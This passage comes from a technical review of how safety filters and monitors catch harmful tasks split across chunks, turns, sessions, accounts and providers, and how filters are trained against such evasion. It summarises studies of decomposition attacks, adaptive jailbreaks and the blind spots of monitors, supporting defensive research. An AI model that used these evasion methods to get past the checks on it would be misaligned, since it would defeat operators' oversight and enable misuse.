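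Chunking helps a filter catch a harmful passage that is intact, but it removes the context needed to connect distant pieces. If the two halves of an exclusive-or message fall in different chunks, each would again score 0. Only the initial check of the whole text could then catch them, and that check becomes less reliable as the text grows. The benchmarks don't reveal this problem because they weren't designed to test for harm that appears only when chunks are combined.

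Chunking also gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. A 32,768-word text has 512 chunks of 64 words. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, the filter would flag about 40% of harmless texts that long. The classifiers in the study already flagged between 4% and 33% of the harmless samples in the shortest texts, although many of those samples came from benchmarks designed to be difficult. The gains in recall might be smaller at the much lower false positive rates that a public service needs.

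Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the whole text together and increasing the focus of the attention components that responded most strongly to harmful passages. This raised the same scores by about 13 points with little overhead. The method could in principle preserve the connections between distant pieces, but they didn't test that.

Larger general-purpose models seem to handle long prompts better than smaller ones. On Kramár and colleagues' prompts of around 900,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of attacks, compared with 8.6% of short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.4% of the long attacks and 16.0% of the short ones. The smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.4% of the long attacks and 11.4% of the short ones. The long and short sets contained different requests, so the small differences for Flash and Pro mean little, but Flash-Lite's increase is too large to dismiss.

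Finding an intact passage is still easier than connecting two pieces. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) comes closer to testing whether monitors can connect pieces, using records of AI agents at work. When a single record contained no evidence about the violation, monitors scored between 49.6% and 50.3%, no better than guessing, at every length from 2 to 64 turns. Supplying paired information and the rule for interpreting it made the task solvable. With this help, two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short records but barely better than chance on long ones, while the other five did not show this drop. Scores on short records did not predict which monitors would fail, so an operator has to test each model at the lengths it will face.

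The best current models can sometimes pick out connected messages almost perfectly. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), researchers planted groups of messages in conversations that led to harmful behaviour, then gave judge models the full transcripts. GPT-6 Astra identified the exact group in 2,516 of 2,520 harmful conversations, without being told how many messages to look for. These figures cover only harmful conversations, so they don't show how often the judge would raise a false alarm. Claude Fable 5.1 was correct in all 1,779 conversations it answered but refused the other 741. An operator who used it as a filter would need a rule for conversations it refuses to judge, and blocking them all could interrupt many harmless users.

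## Can a defender connect pieces requested in separate turns, sessions or accounts?

A defender can connect some of the pieces if it keeps earlier requests and can tell which belong together. This is fairly easy within one conversation, where monitors detect most split tasks but often flag them at the wrong moment. Across sessions and accounts, the defender must link requests by account or by content. Both methods miss many attacks and flag some harmless users.

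### Judging one request at a time

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, which are language models that can operate tools such as databases and messaging systems. The researchers built the tasks from 101 templates, each a graph of ordinary actions that together achieve a harmful goal. A language model then split each task into an average of six subtasks. The split was meant to separate each action from the details that would make it harmful, so the tasks come close to compositional harm, which exists only in the combination of subtasks.

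Three safety classifiers then assessed each subtask separately and labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of them benign. The researchers checked a sample of 150 and agreed with at least 94% of each classifier's labels. Most of the labels are already right, so better training on single requests would help little. If each subtask had an independent 3% chance of being flagged, a task with six subtasks would trigger at least one flag 17% of the time. Those flags would be useful only if the classifiers flagged comparable harmless requests much less often, which the test didn't measure.

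The researchers also gave the tasks to seven agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They cleared the conversation after each subtask to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each one.

| Agents | Outcome | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of the seven | Refused | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Six of the seven | Fully completed | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
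| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Refused | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Fully completed | 15.7% | 32.0% |

When agents failed to complete a split task, it was usually because they made mistakes using the tools. Refusals caused at most 32% of these failures, so completion rates could rise as agents become more capable.

The agent in this test had no memory of earlier subtasks, so it could build on them only through the files and databases it had changed. A company that owns those systems could look for harm in the accumulated changes, even if the AI provider sees only sessions that look unrelated. This wouldn't help when the attacker only wants information.

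Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, describes criminals who got past models' safeguards by splitting risky actions across sessions and files.

### Following one conversation

In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor, a language model that reads the accumulated requests each time a new message arrives and estimates how likely they are to serve a harmful goal. To test it, the researchers built DecomposedHarm, a collection of tasks split into subtasks that look benign. Each harmful task has a label marking the subtask at which the goal becomes achievable, and a monitor gets credit for flagging the task by that point.

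In one study, inserting random harmless subtasks made the harmful goal harder to recognise. A monitor that reads the whole conversation still has all the pieces, but it has to identify which ones belong together.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, reran this monitor in a larger comparison at Oxford. Their benchmark has about 6,200 agent transcripts. Some contain decomposition attacks, and others contain prompt injections, in which a tool returns text with harmful instructions for the agent. The decomposition transcripts use 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from DecomposedHarm, with 3 to 13 requests in each harmful task. In a harder version, an unrelated harmless request has a 50% chance of appearing in each gap between harmful requests.

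The benchmark asks when a monitor raises the alarm as well as whether it does. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window,

$$W = [E,\; O_{\text{exec}}],$$

where $E$ is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful, and $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the action that completes the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and delivers stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag at message 30 counts as timely. A flag at message 1 is too early, and one at message 71 is too late.

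These are the decomposition results for five monitors running on the same 26-billion-parameter model. The thresholds let each monitor flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts, and they can differ in the last two columns.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
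| The whole conversation, for its overall purpose | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a first model extracts from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |
| User and tool messages, with a prompt from Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues | 0.945 | 94% | 14% |

All five monitors had high AUC scores, but even the monitor with the best timing raised its first flag inside the window in only half of the harmful transcripts.

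Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that many responded to preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. In one case, nothing in the conversation up to that point was harmful. The benchmark's scoring is also part of the problem, because the window opens with a message from the agent and a monitor that flags the user's request just before it gets no credit. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the share of timely flags by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors tested this way.

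An early flag still stops the attack, so the timing scores understate how well a monitor serves an operator who only wants to prevent harm. Timing matters more for harmless users. They also take preparatory steps, so a monitor that reacts to preparation will interrupt some people who would never have gone further.

The researchers tested for a similar error using copies of harmful transcripts, changed so that the agent refuses at the point where it had originally committed to harm. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. An operator might want to know about such a user, but a flag in these cases doesn't mean the agent did anything harmful.

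The first row of the table suggests that this benchmark is easier than DecompBench. A monitor that reads only the agent's current message cannot connect pieces, yet it flags 78% of the harmful transcripts, so many of the agent's individual actions must look harmful by themselves. The high AUC scores show that monitors can recognise a split task once its pieces carry some evidence of harm, but are less informative about pieces that carry none.

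The timing scores are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When they chose thresholds on separate data, the share of timely flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average. Language models wrote the transcripts and marked where the harm begins. In a check of 40 transcripts, two models marked exactly the same message in only 67.5% of them.

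### Keeping a record for each account

A monitor that follows only one conversation at a time cannot use evidence from earlier ones. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies a defender that records each account's requests across sessions.

They first needed questions that attackers would have a reason to split. From 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions that strong models without safeguards agreed on, safety-trained models refused, and two weaker models usually got wrong. An attacker with a weak model would therefore need a strong model's help to do better. As in Glukhov and colleagues' decomposition attack, the weak model writes the subquestions and combines the strong model's answers.

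GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and an improved decomposition attack raised it to 50.6%. On models that refused less often, conventional jailbreaks worked about as well as decomposition or better. Decomposition therefore helps attackers most against the models with the strongest refusal training.

The researchers then tried to detect the subquestions one at a time. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is random guessing, and further training on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76. The same training gave 0.89 for ordinary jailbreak prompts. The harmless examples were subquestions from WMDP, the dangerous-knowledge test described earlier, so both classes covered similar science. Distinguishing attacks from everyday traffic would be easier.

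The simplest account-level defence reads only an account's most recent requests, fewer than 100 of them. It works when about half of an attacker's requests are harmful, but the attacker can push the harmful ones out of the record by adding enough harmless ones. Brown and colleagues therefore replaced the recent history with a buffer of the 30 requests that scored highest for harm across the account's whole history. At each new request, a language model reads the buffer and decides whether to block the account.

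With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for accounts. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model seems better at connecting requests when given them together.

Harmless requests can still crowd out harmful ones, because a weak filter selects what enters the buffer. If an attacker hides 12 harmful requests among 388 harmless ones and the filter has an AUC of 0.76, then on average $0.24 \times 388 \approx 93$ harmless requests will score higher than any given harmful one, so many of the 12 would miss a buffer with 30 places. An attacker can choose harmless requests on a related subject, since off-topic ones would score lower and be less effective. In the researchers' tests, adding harmless requests reduced the precision of every classifier, even with the buffer.

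### Linking requests without knowing who sent them

Account records are of little use if the attacker sends each piece from a different account. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes the worst case, in which requests from all users arrive in one mixed stream without reliable identifying information. Its system therefore links requests by content alone.

TwinGate processes each request with two encoders, small models that convert text into a vector (a list of numbers). The first is a standard encoder that gives similar vectors to texts with similar wording and subject. The researchers trained the second to give similar vectors to requests that serve the same harmful goal, even when they differ in wording and apparent subject. For every request, the system stores both vectors and its decision on that request.

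Let $s_t$ be the first encoder's vector for the new request and $z_t$ the second's. The system compares each vector with every stored one and keeps the highest similarity:

$$m_{\text{sem}} = \max_{j<t}\; s_t \cdot s_j, \qquad m_{\text{int}} = \max_{j<t}\; z_t \cdot z_j.$$

All the vectors have length 1, so a similarity of 1 means that two vectors are identical. The decision then takes two steps:

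1. If $m_{\text{sem}}$ exceeds its threshold, the request nearly repeats an earlier one, and the system reuses the earlier decision.
2. Otherwise, the system blocks the request if $m_{\text{int}}$ exceeds a second threshold, and allows it if not.

With invented thresholds of 0.95 and 0.80, the rule works like this:

| Request | $m_{\text{sem}}$ | $m_{\text{int}}$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First piece of a harmful task | 0.40 | 0.30 | Allow |
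| Repeat of an allowed harmless question | 0.98 | Not used | Allow |
| Second piece, sent from another account | 0.35 | 0.87 | Block |
| Harmless question on a related subject | 0.50 | 0.83 | Block by mistake |

The first step prevents false alarms on common questions, which would otherwise match earlier copies of themselves. But anyone who repeats a wrongly blocked question is blocked again.

The second step needs only one match, and the matching request doesn't have to be one that the system blocked. The researchers tested stricter versions that require two or three matches:

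| Matches required | Harmful goals detected | Average position of the first blocked piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

Even the fastest version lets an average of 1.65 pieces through before it blocks one. A goal counts as detected if the system blocks any of its pieces, so the recall figure includes cases where the attacker has already received some useful answers.

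On the main test, TwinGate's recall exceeded 0.76 with a false positive rate below 0.002. That limit is about four times the rate at which Anthropic's 2026 production system flags traffic. If a million requests included pieces of 20 harmful goals, TwinGate would interrupt about 15 of the goals and wrongly block up to 2,000 harmless requests. At the highest speed the researchers measured, about 1,700 requests per second, it could wrongly block up to about 294,000 a day.

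For comparison, the researchers ran a version of the sequential monitor with a fixed-length history. It flagged more than 10% of harmless requests and handled less than a tenth as many requests per second. The comparison probably understates that monitor's performance, because Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues designed it to follow a single user's session.

TwinGate's false positive rate could be higher in a large service. The system looks for the closest match among all stored requests, so a larger store gives each harmless request more chances to match something by accident. If every stored request had the same small, independent chance of a false match, storing ten times as many requests would cause nearly ten times as many false alarms at the same threshold. The researchers stored up to 7 million requests in one test, but they measured speed in that test, not errors.

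### Can an attacker evade the matching?

Sun and colleagues tested TwinGate against an automated attacker that splits a task and adjusts its requests when it meets resistance. TwinGate cut the attacker's success rate from 99% to 9%. The rate rose to 16% when another model paraphrased every piece, and to 18% when the attacker had the trained encoder and could search for wording that moved each request away from the blocked ones. Extra attempts didn't help in any of these tests.

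The 9% is low for a system that misses almost a quarter of harmful goals on the main test. The researchers attribute this to the attacker's failed attempts, which also enter the store and make later pieces easier to match. An attacker who plans the split offline and sends only a few requests would leave less in the store to match. The researchers also used this attack framework to create TwinGate's training data, so a very different way of splitting tasks might succeed more often.

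They give a theoretical reason why fine splitting should become difficult. Each piece already sent rules out some fraction $\gamma$ of the possible wordings for the next one. If these exclusions are independent, finding an acceptable wording for piece $i$ takes about

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{i-1}}$$

attempts. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the tenth piece takes 512 attempts, but the sixth takes only 32. An attacker who has a copy of the encoder can make those attempts privately, so this offers limited protection against a task with six pieces.

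An attacker can also evade TwinGate by waiting between requests. One 40-gigabyte graphics processor holds about 6 million stored requests, which is an hour of traffic at 1,700 requests per second. To save space, TwinGate can merge similar requests and discard those that have gone longest without a match. Detection held up well when the store could hold only 25% as many entries as there were requests, even with the harmful pieces spaced as far apart as possible. It fell noticeably at 15% and severely at 10%. At the 25% ratio, the same processor covers about four hours of traffic, which is too short to connect pieces sent a day apart. Larger databases would extend the period but require more hardware and longer retention.

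### What joining records demands of users

Any defence against slow attacks depends on how long the operator keeps data. With its usual 30-day retention period, Anthropic can compare pieces sent a week apart but not two months apart. A longer period would catch slower attacks but would also mean keeping everyone else's requests for longer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that storing requests indefinitely would violate privacy principles. Storing vectors instead of text reduces what a reader can see directly, but the vectors are still derived from each person's writing.

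Account-level defences also depend on knowing who is behind an account. Brown and colleagues argue that changing accounts is difficult for an attacker, who needs new payment or verification details and may create a pattern that the provider can detect. They suggest that stronger identity or payment checks would make it harder. As evidence that action against accounts can work, they cite an espionage campaign in which attackers split intrusions into plausible requests. Anthropic disrupted the campaign partly by banning accounts. Anthropic's report doesn't specify how the attackers distributed their activity across identities, so the case doesn't show that a provider can link accounts that an attacker deliberately keeps apart.

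Stricter checks would affect people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, including those asking about their health or their employer. A company can also serve thousands of people through one account. A record for that account would combine all their requests, and unrelated questions from different people could look like one split task.

People with legitimate related questions are the most likely to be wrongly flagged. A fire investigator and an arsonist may both ask about faulty wiring, and several such questions make the investigator look more suspicious than one does. Brown and colleagues' test is a rough guide to this problem because its harmless users also asked about sensitive science. An AUC of 0.86 means that a randomly chosen harmless user looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen attacker about one time in seven.

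The harm from a false alarm depends on what the defender does next. TwinGate blocks one request, and the user can ask something else. But its decision can depend on a stranger's earlier question, which the user cannot know about or contest. Brown and colleagues' defence refuses all later requests from a flagged account, so one false alarm can lock a researcher out of the service. An operator could instead send flagged accounts to human reviewers. This would avoid many wrongful blocks, but employees would read the conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

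### When the pieces go to several providers

Even a provider with perfect records of its own traffic can't see requests sent to other providers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* how an attacker could exploit this. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. The attacker gives the difficult part to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the harmful part to a weaker model that doesn't.

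In one experiment, the goal was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote a secure program, and Llama 2 70B then edited it to add the flaw. GPT-4 judged that the combination succeeded in 43% of 300 cases. Claude alone never succeeded, and Llama alone succeeded in 2% of cases, or 3% when it carried out both steps itself. The gain was smaller for some weaker models, such as Mistral 7B, which succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with Claude's help.

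Claude's provider would have seen a request for secure code and a correct answer. No filter on that exchange could detect the attack, because the harmful purpose appeared only in the request to the weaker model. If the attacker runs that model on their own computer, no provider sees that request.

The same problem arises when an attacker divides the pieces among several strong models. Suppose six pieces carry evidence of 2 each, and three providers receive two pieces each. Each provider's total is 4, which is below an alarm threshold of 10, but the combined total is 12. If the harm arises only when certain pieces are combined, and those pieces go to different providers, no provider has any evidence.

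Providers would have to compare their customers' requests to recover the missing evidence. This would extend the retention and privacy problems to every company involved, and an attacker could still use a model outside the arrangement. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a criminal whose model refused to continue partway through an operation. The criminal switched to an uncensored model, which finished the work.

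A provider of a leading model still has some advantage when weaker models can't supply the difficult pieces. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the attacker's own model did little better than guessing without help, so the attacker had to send the important subquestions to a strong model. If only one provider can answer them, its records contain most of the evidence. That advantage shrinks as more companies offer comparable models and as privately run models improve.

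## What would training a filter against evasion require?

Developers can train a filter to recognise more split content, but only in text the filter reads. The improvement is reliable only for the kinds of splits they include in training. They also need harmless examples split in the same ways, or the filter may learn to treat splitting as a sign of harm. In published tests, attackers who adapted to a defence usually got past it, although few of those tests involved splitting.

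### Training against the worst split

In adversarial training, developers train a filter on examples that an attacker, usually a program, has altered to fool it. For splitting, the goal is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \ell\big(f_\theta(s(x)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an exchange, and its label $y$ is 1 if the exchange is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every split the developers consider, and $s(x)$ is the exchange after one of those splits. The filter, with parameters $\theta$, gives the split exchange the score $f_\theta(s(x))$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong score. The inner maximum is the penalty for the split that the filter handles worst. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize this worst penalty, averaged over exchanges.

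Suppose two filters score the same harmful text in three arrangements. The penalty for a score $p$ is $-\ln p$.

| Filter | One piece | Two pieces | Six pieces | Average penalty | Worst penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Training on the average penalty favours filter A, while min-max training favours filter B. With a threshold of 0.7, an attacker can get past A by splitting the content into six pieces, but B stops all three arrangements.

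The objective does not limit the penalty for splits outside $\mathcal{S}$, so filter B could still fail on a split into twelve pieces. Similarly, a designer who tested CUSUM only on the lightly padded text in the earlier example would not learn that heavier padding defeats it.

Developers also can't compute the inner maximum exactly, because there are about 8 trillion ways to cut a 1,000-word text into six pieces at word boundaries, even without adding filler or changing the wording. They have to search for bad cases instead, and a search can miss the worst one.

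Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, use such a search to train an input filter. Their automated attacker has about 200 strategies for disguising a prompt and can combine up to three, which gives roughly 8 million sequences. For each training prompt, it makes a limited number of attempts and keeps the first disguised version that the filter misclassifies, or the last version if none succeeds. The training loss adds the penalty on this version, $\tilde{x}$, to the penalty on the original prompt:

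$$\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), y\big) + \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big).$$

The second term keeps the filter accurate on undisguised prompts.

### Training can't supply missing text

Suppose a filter reads only part of an exchange, and that part is equally common in harmful and harmless exchanges. The filter then flags the same share of both, so its recall equals its false positive rate. Training on more examples can't change this, because it holds for any parameters the filter could learn. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the filter would catch one harmful exchange in 2,000.

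Training can help with dilution, because each span the filter reads contains some evidence. It can also teach a filter to connect two pieces that are both in its scoring context, as in the exclusive-or example. If the second piece is in another session or went to another provider, the defender has to give the filter that text before training can help.

A probe is also limited by the guarded model's ability to interpret the text. He et al. tested their probe on text encoded with five character-level ciphers. Llama 3.1 8B couldn't interpret the ciphers, and the probe's AUC was only about 60%. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to understand the ciphers, the same probe reached 98.85% without retraining, compared with 99.90% on plain text.

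This suggests that a probe can recognise some disguises it was never trained on, provided the guarded model can decode them. The low score before fine-tuning is less of a concern, since a model that can't decode a request is unlikely to give a useful answer. An external classifier could miss a disguise that only the guarded model can decode. But the encoded texts were complete, so the test doesn't show whether a probe can detect a model connecting scattered pieces.

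A high AUC can also hide poor recall at a usable threshold. Two very different filters could both have an AUC of 98.85%:

| How the filter's errors are distributed | AUC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15% of harmless items score above every harmful item | 98.85% | 0% |
| 1.15% of harmful items score below every harmless item | 98.85% | At least 98.85% |

In the first filter, the highest-scoring 1% of harmless items score higher than every harmful item, so a threshold that allows only 1% false alarms misses everything harmful. Real filters fall between these extremes. The change from plain text to ciphers also looks larger when expressed as an error rate, because the share of wrongly ranked pairs rises from 0.10% to 1.15%.

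### Making splits that are still harmful

The training set needs splits that vary in the number of pieces, the distance between them, the filler around them and how much evidence each piece carries. If every example has six pieces with a paragraph between them, the filter may learn that pattern and miss other splits.

Language models can generate these examples, but they need suitable training first. *ADVERSA (2026)* describes an automated attacker trained only on single-turn examples. In longer conversations, its messages drifted towards the cooperative tone of the model it was attacking. The researchers cut the maximum length from 30 turns to 10, but the attacker still refused to continue three times. They concluded that the attacker needed multi-turn training data that rewards staying on the objective.

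Sharma and colleagues addressed long-context and multi-turn attacks differently in the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers. They gave descriptions of known jailbreaks to a model without refusal training and had it write attack templates, which they filled in with further model calls. Altering the training data in more ways generally made the classifiers more robust.

Developers then need to check that each split still leads to a harmful answer, because rewriting a question to hide the harm can also remove it. When Sharma and colleagues sent a sample of their red-teamers' prompts to a model with no refusal training or filters, only about 16% got an answer with at least half the usual detail. They think this is because many attackers had changed the meaning of the question to get past the safeguards. Labelling every such prompt harmful in the training set would teach the filter to block many harmless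 questions.

For split content, the check has to assess the reassembled answer, because a grader that reads each piece separately would judge every example of compositional harm harmless and reject it. In their Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues used a comparable check for rewritten prompts, in which an automated grader compared the response with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. An attack counted as successful only if the filter missed it and the response was at least as harmful as that answer.

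Attackers can exploit a weak check of whether an attack succeeded. In early runs of the Gemini study, an automated search learned to write prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. Some of Sharma and colleagues' red-teamers raised their scores by eliciting very long answers that mentioned many of the expected topics but were less useful than an unguarded model's answers. A training programme that rewarded either method would focus on attacks that give the user little or nothing.

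### Labels and harmless counterparts

Each training example needs a label for the whole and labels for its parts. If a harmful exchange consists of six pieces that are each harmless alone, labelling every piece harmful would teach the filter to flag ordinary text. With labels only for the separate pieces, the filter would not learn that the combination is harmful. A streaming filter also needs a label marking which piece completes the harm, and SingStreamBench's labelling method can provide it.

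If these labels come from an existing filter, the new filter can learn to miss the same content. For *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) labelled individual tokens with Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming classifier described earlier. This is a cheap way to label a large dataset, but if the classifier misses split content, it will label that content safe.

The training set also needs harmless tasks split in the same ways as the harmful ones. Otherwise the filter can do well in training just by detecting splitting. Suppose every harmful training example is split and every harmless one is intact, but 2% of harmless users divide their work into similar steps. A filter that learned to flag splitting would wrongly flag 2% of harmless exchanges, 40 times the overall flag rate of Anthropic's 2026 system.

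For this reason, Qi and colleagues apply their disguises to harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues included harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity in their training data, but the probe they selected still flagged 11.48% of the harmless multi-turn test conversations. They made many of the training examples by joining single-turn conversations. Joined conversations may lack the gradual development of a real task, which would make them less useful for training.

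The filter in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks (2026)* receives a group of related questions, and its instructions include three labelled demonstrations: a harmful task split into questions, a harmless task split the same way, and a group of questions on unrelated topics, also labelled harmless. The second demonstration shows that splitting up a task is normal, and the third shows that a group of requests doesn't always serve a single goal.

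### Testing for new methods at the same false alarm rate

A fair test uses families of attack that were absent from training. Rewording the training attacks only tests whether the filter recognises a known method in new words. Sharma and colleagues tested on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and text changes absent from their training data, including some entirely new jailbreaks. To test for splitting, developers could train the filter on harmful content split within one response and test it on content split across several turns, as long as the filter can read all of those turns.

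Developers should also attack the filter again after each round of training, since attacks that fooled the old version may not expose the new one's weaknesses. Qi and colleagues' attacker therefore generates new examples against the current filter in every round. It also succeeded more than 92% of the time against each model they tested from two earlier projects that had trained an attacker and a defender together. Those projects trained the guarded model itself, not a separate filter, but the result shows that surviving one automated attacker doesn't guarantee protection against another.

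Each comparison should also hold the false positive rate fixed. If retraining raises recall on split attacks from 40% to 70% but raises false positives from 0.05% to 0.5%, the old filter might have done as well with a lower threshold. After each round, developers can reset the threshold on harmless data to keep the false positive rate the same, then measure recall. That data should include plenty of harmless tasks done in steps, so that a low average doesn't hide false alarms on them.

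### Recent attempts to train on fragments and conversations

Several projects from 2026 meet some of these requirements. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* trains a small retrieval model to group questions by the goal they serve, much as Sun and colleagues did for TwinGate. A language model then classifies the retrieved group. Because it was trained for this task, the small model found more of the harmful goals than much larger general-purpose retrieval models, whichever classifier it was paired with.

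Increasing the classifier's size beyond 8 billion parameters made its flags more accurate, but it missed many more harmful goals. The classifier with the lowest false positive rate also missed substantially more than the others. The main test used paraphrased questions, so it measures resistance to new wording better than resistance to new ways of splitting a task.

*Defensive M2S (2026)* trains guard models on conversations compressed into a single turn, which reduces the computation needed to read long conversations. It builds on earlier evidence that multi-turn jailbreaks can still work when compressed this way. A filter trained like this could read pieces from many turns together. But if the compression leaves out a piece, or the reply that gives the piece its meaning, the filter can't use it.

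Wang and colleagues' FreoStream is closer to an ordinary streaming output filter. They rewrote the prompts in a public safety dataset with various jailbreaks and used the results to train a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. When the filter flags a token, a second component predicts how the response will continue and checks whether that continuation is harmful. The system stops the response only if both detect harm.

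| Version | Average attack success | Harmless responses refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original streaming filter | 17.18% | 28.37% |
| Retrained filter alone | 12.03% | 28.71% |
| Original filter with the second component | 17.10% | 7.11% |
| Full system | 12.51% | 7.20% |

The retraining accounts for the drop in attack success, and the second component accounts for nearly all of the drop in refusals. The second component runs only after the first filter flags something, so it can't catch split content that the first filter misses. One of the four jailbreaks tested still succeeded 27% of the time. All four were fixed, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker adapted to the new system.

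Qi and colleagues report stronger results for their input filter, which caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks and passed nearly all the prompts in standard harmless sets. That average doesn't measure how often a new attacker would succeed against the finished filter. The filter also checks only prompts, and the attacks tested mainly disguise a request rather than split its answer into pieces.

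### The Gemini test with rewritten attacks

Testing a filter on known attacks can greatly overstate how well it works. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the selected probe missed 2.41% of attacks that used published jailbreaks, but 42.46% when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story.

| Filter | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless security prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
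|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 42.46% | 6.71% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.87% | 6.71% | 13.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.65% | 14.09% | 19.67% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 14.15% | 16.78% | 75.41% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 3.94% | 17.45% | 70.49% |

The filters that missed the fewest rewritten attacks also flagged the most harmless security prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many attacks as the selected probe but flagged twice as many harmless prompts. So the table can't show which filter would catch the most attacks at the same false positive rate.

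The attacker in this set, which the researchers call adaptive, was fairly weak because it rewrote each request only once and didn't adjust to the filter's response. The researchers had first tried an attacker that learned from up to ten failed attempts, but it did no better than ten independent first attempts. They then optimised the attacker's instructions, which raised its single-attempt success rate from 20% to 26%. A more capable adaptive attacker could do better, and the researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

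The results are evidence that filters generalise poorly to new disguises, but they don't measure how often an output filter misses split content, because each rewritten attack was a single prompt and the probes read only inputs.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated a prompt, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

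The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported success rates near zero. Three of the defences trained models against existing attacks. One of these had allowed 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but a search designed to beat it succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks didn't generalise. The classifiers became meaningfully robust only when training included a search for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack in the search.

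Even a min-max objective may not be enough. Data Sentinel, another of the 12 defences, is a prompt-injection detector trained with one. Nasr and colleagues evaded it in every case they tested, using prompts that redefined the assigned task instead of openly telling the model to ignore it. If the training search included few attacks of that kind, this is a failure outside $\mathcal{S}$, which the formula allows.

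Four other defences were separate filters. The automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Many successful prompts looked harmless out of context, so the filters couldn't have caught them without many more false alarms. Adding more filters didn't solve the problem either.

These results don't show how often splitting attacks would succeed against a large commercial service. At least three of the four filters were small classifiers for prompt injection, and the automated attacker received their confidence scores, whereas a commercial service may reveal only that it blocked a response. The researchers also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether an attack was possible, not how much computing power it would take. But human attackers succeeded in every scenario, even with limited information, so hiding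 the scores is unlikely to be enough protection.

### Raising the cost and patching quickly

Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, although they argue that developers shouldn't call such filters robust.

Partial protection can matter more for a long task than for a single question. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a process, a rate based on their most successful red-teamer. If only detailed answers are useful and the steps are independent, the chance of completing ten steps is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The real protection is probably weaker, because an attacker who can retry failed steps would do much better, and one successful method may work on many steps.

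Developers can also patch a filter after someone finds an attack. With Constitutional Classifiers, they can add a rule to the constitution, generate new training data from it and retrain. For a new method of splitting, they would add varied examples of it to $\mathcal{S}$, along with harmless tasks split the same way. The examples should vary because a filter retrained only on the reported prompt might miss a reworded version.

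The value of patching depends on how quickly attackers find new methods. Suppose an attacker needs $F$ hours to find one, and the operator needs $P$ hours to notice and patch it. If the attacker starts looking for the next method only after the patch, they have a working attack for a share

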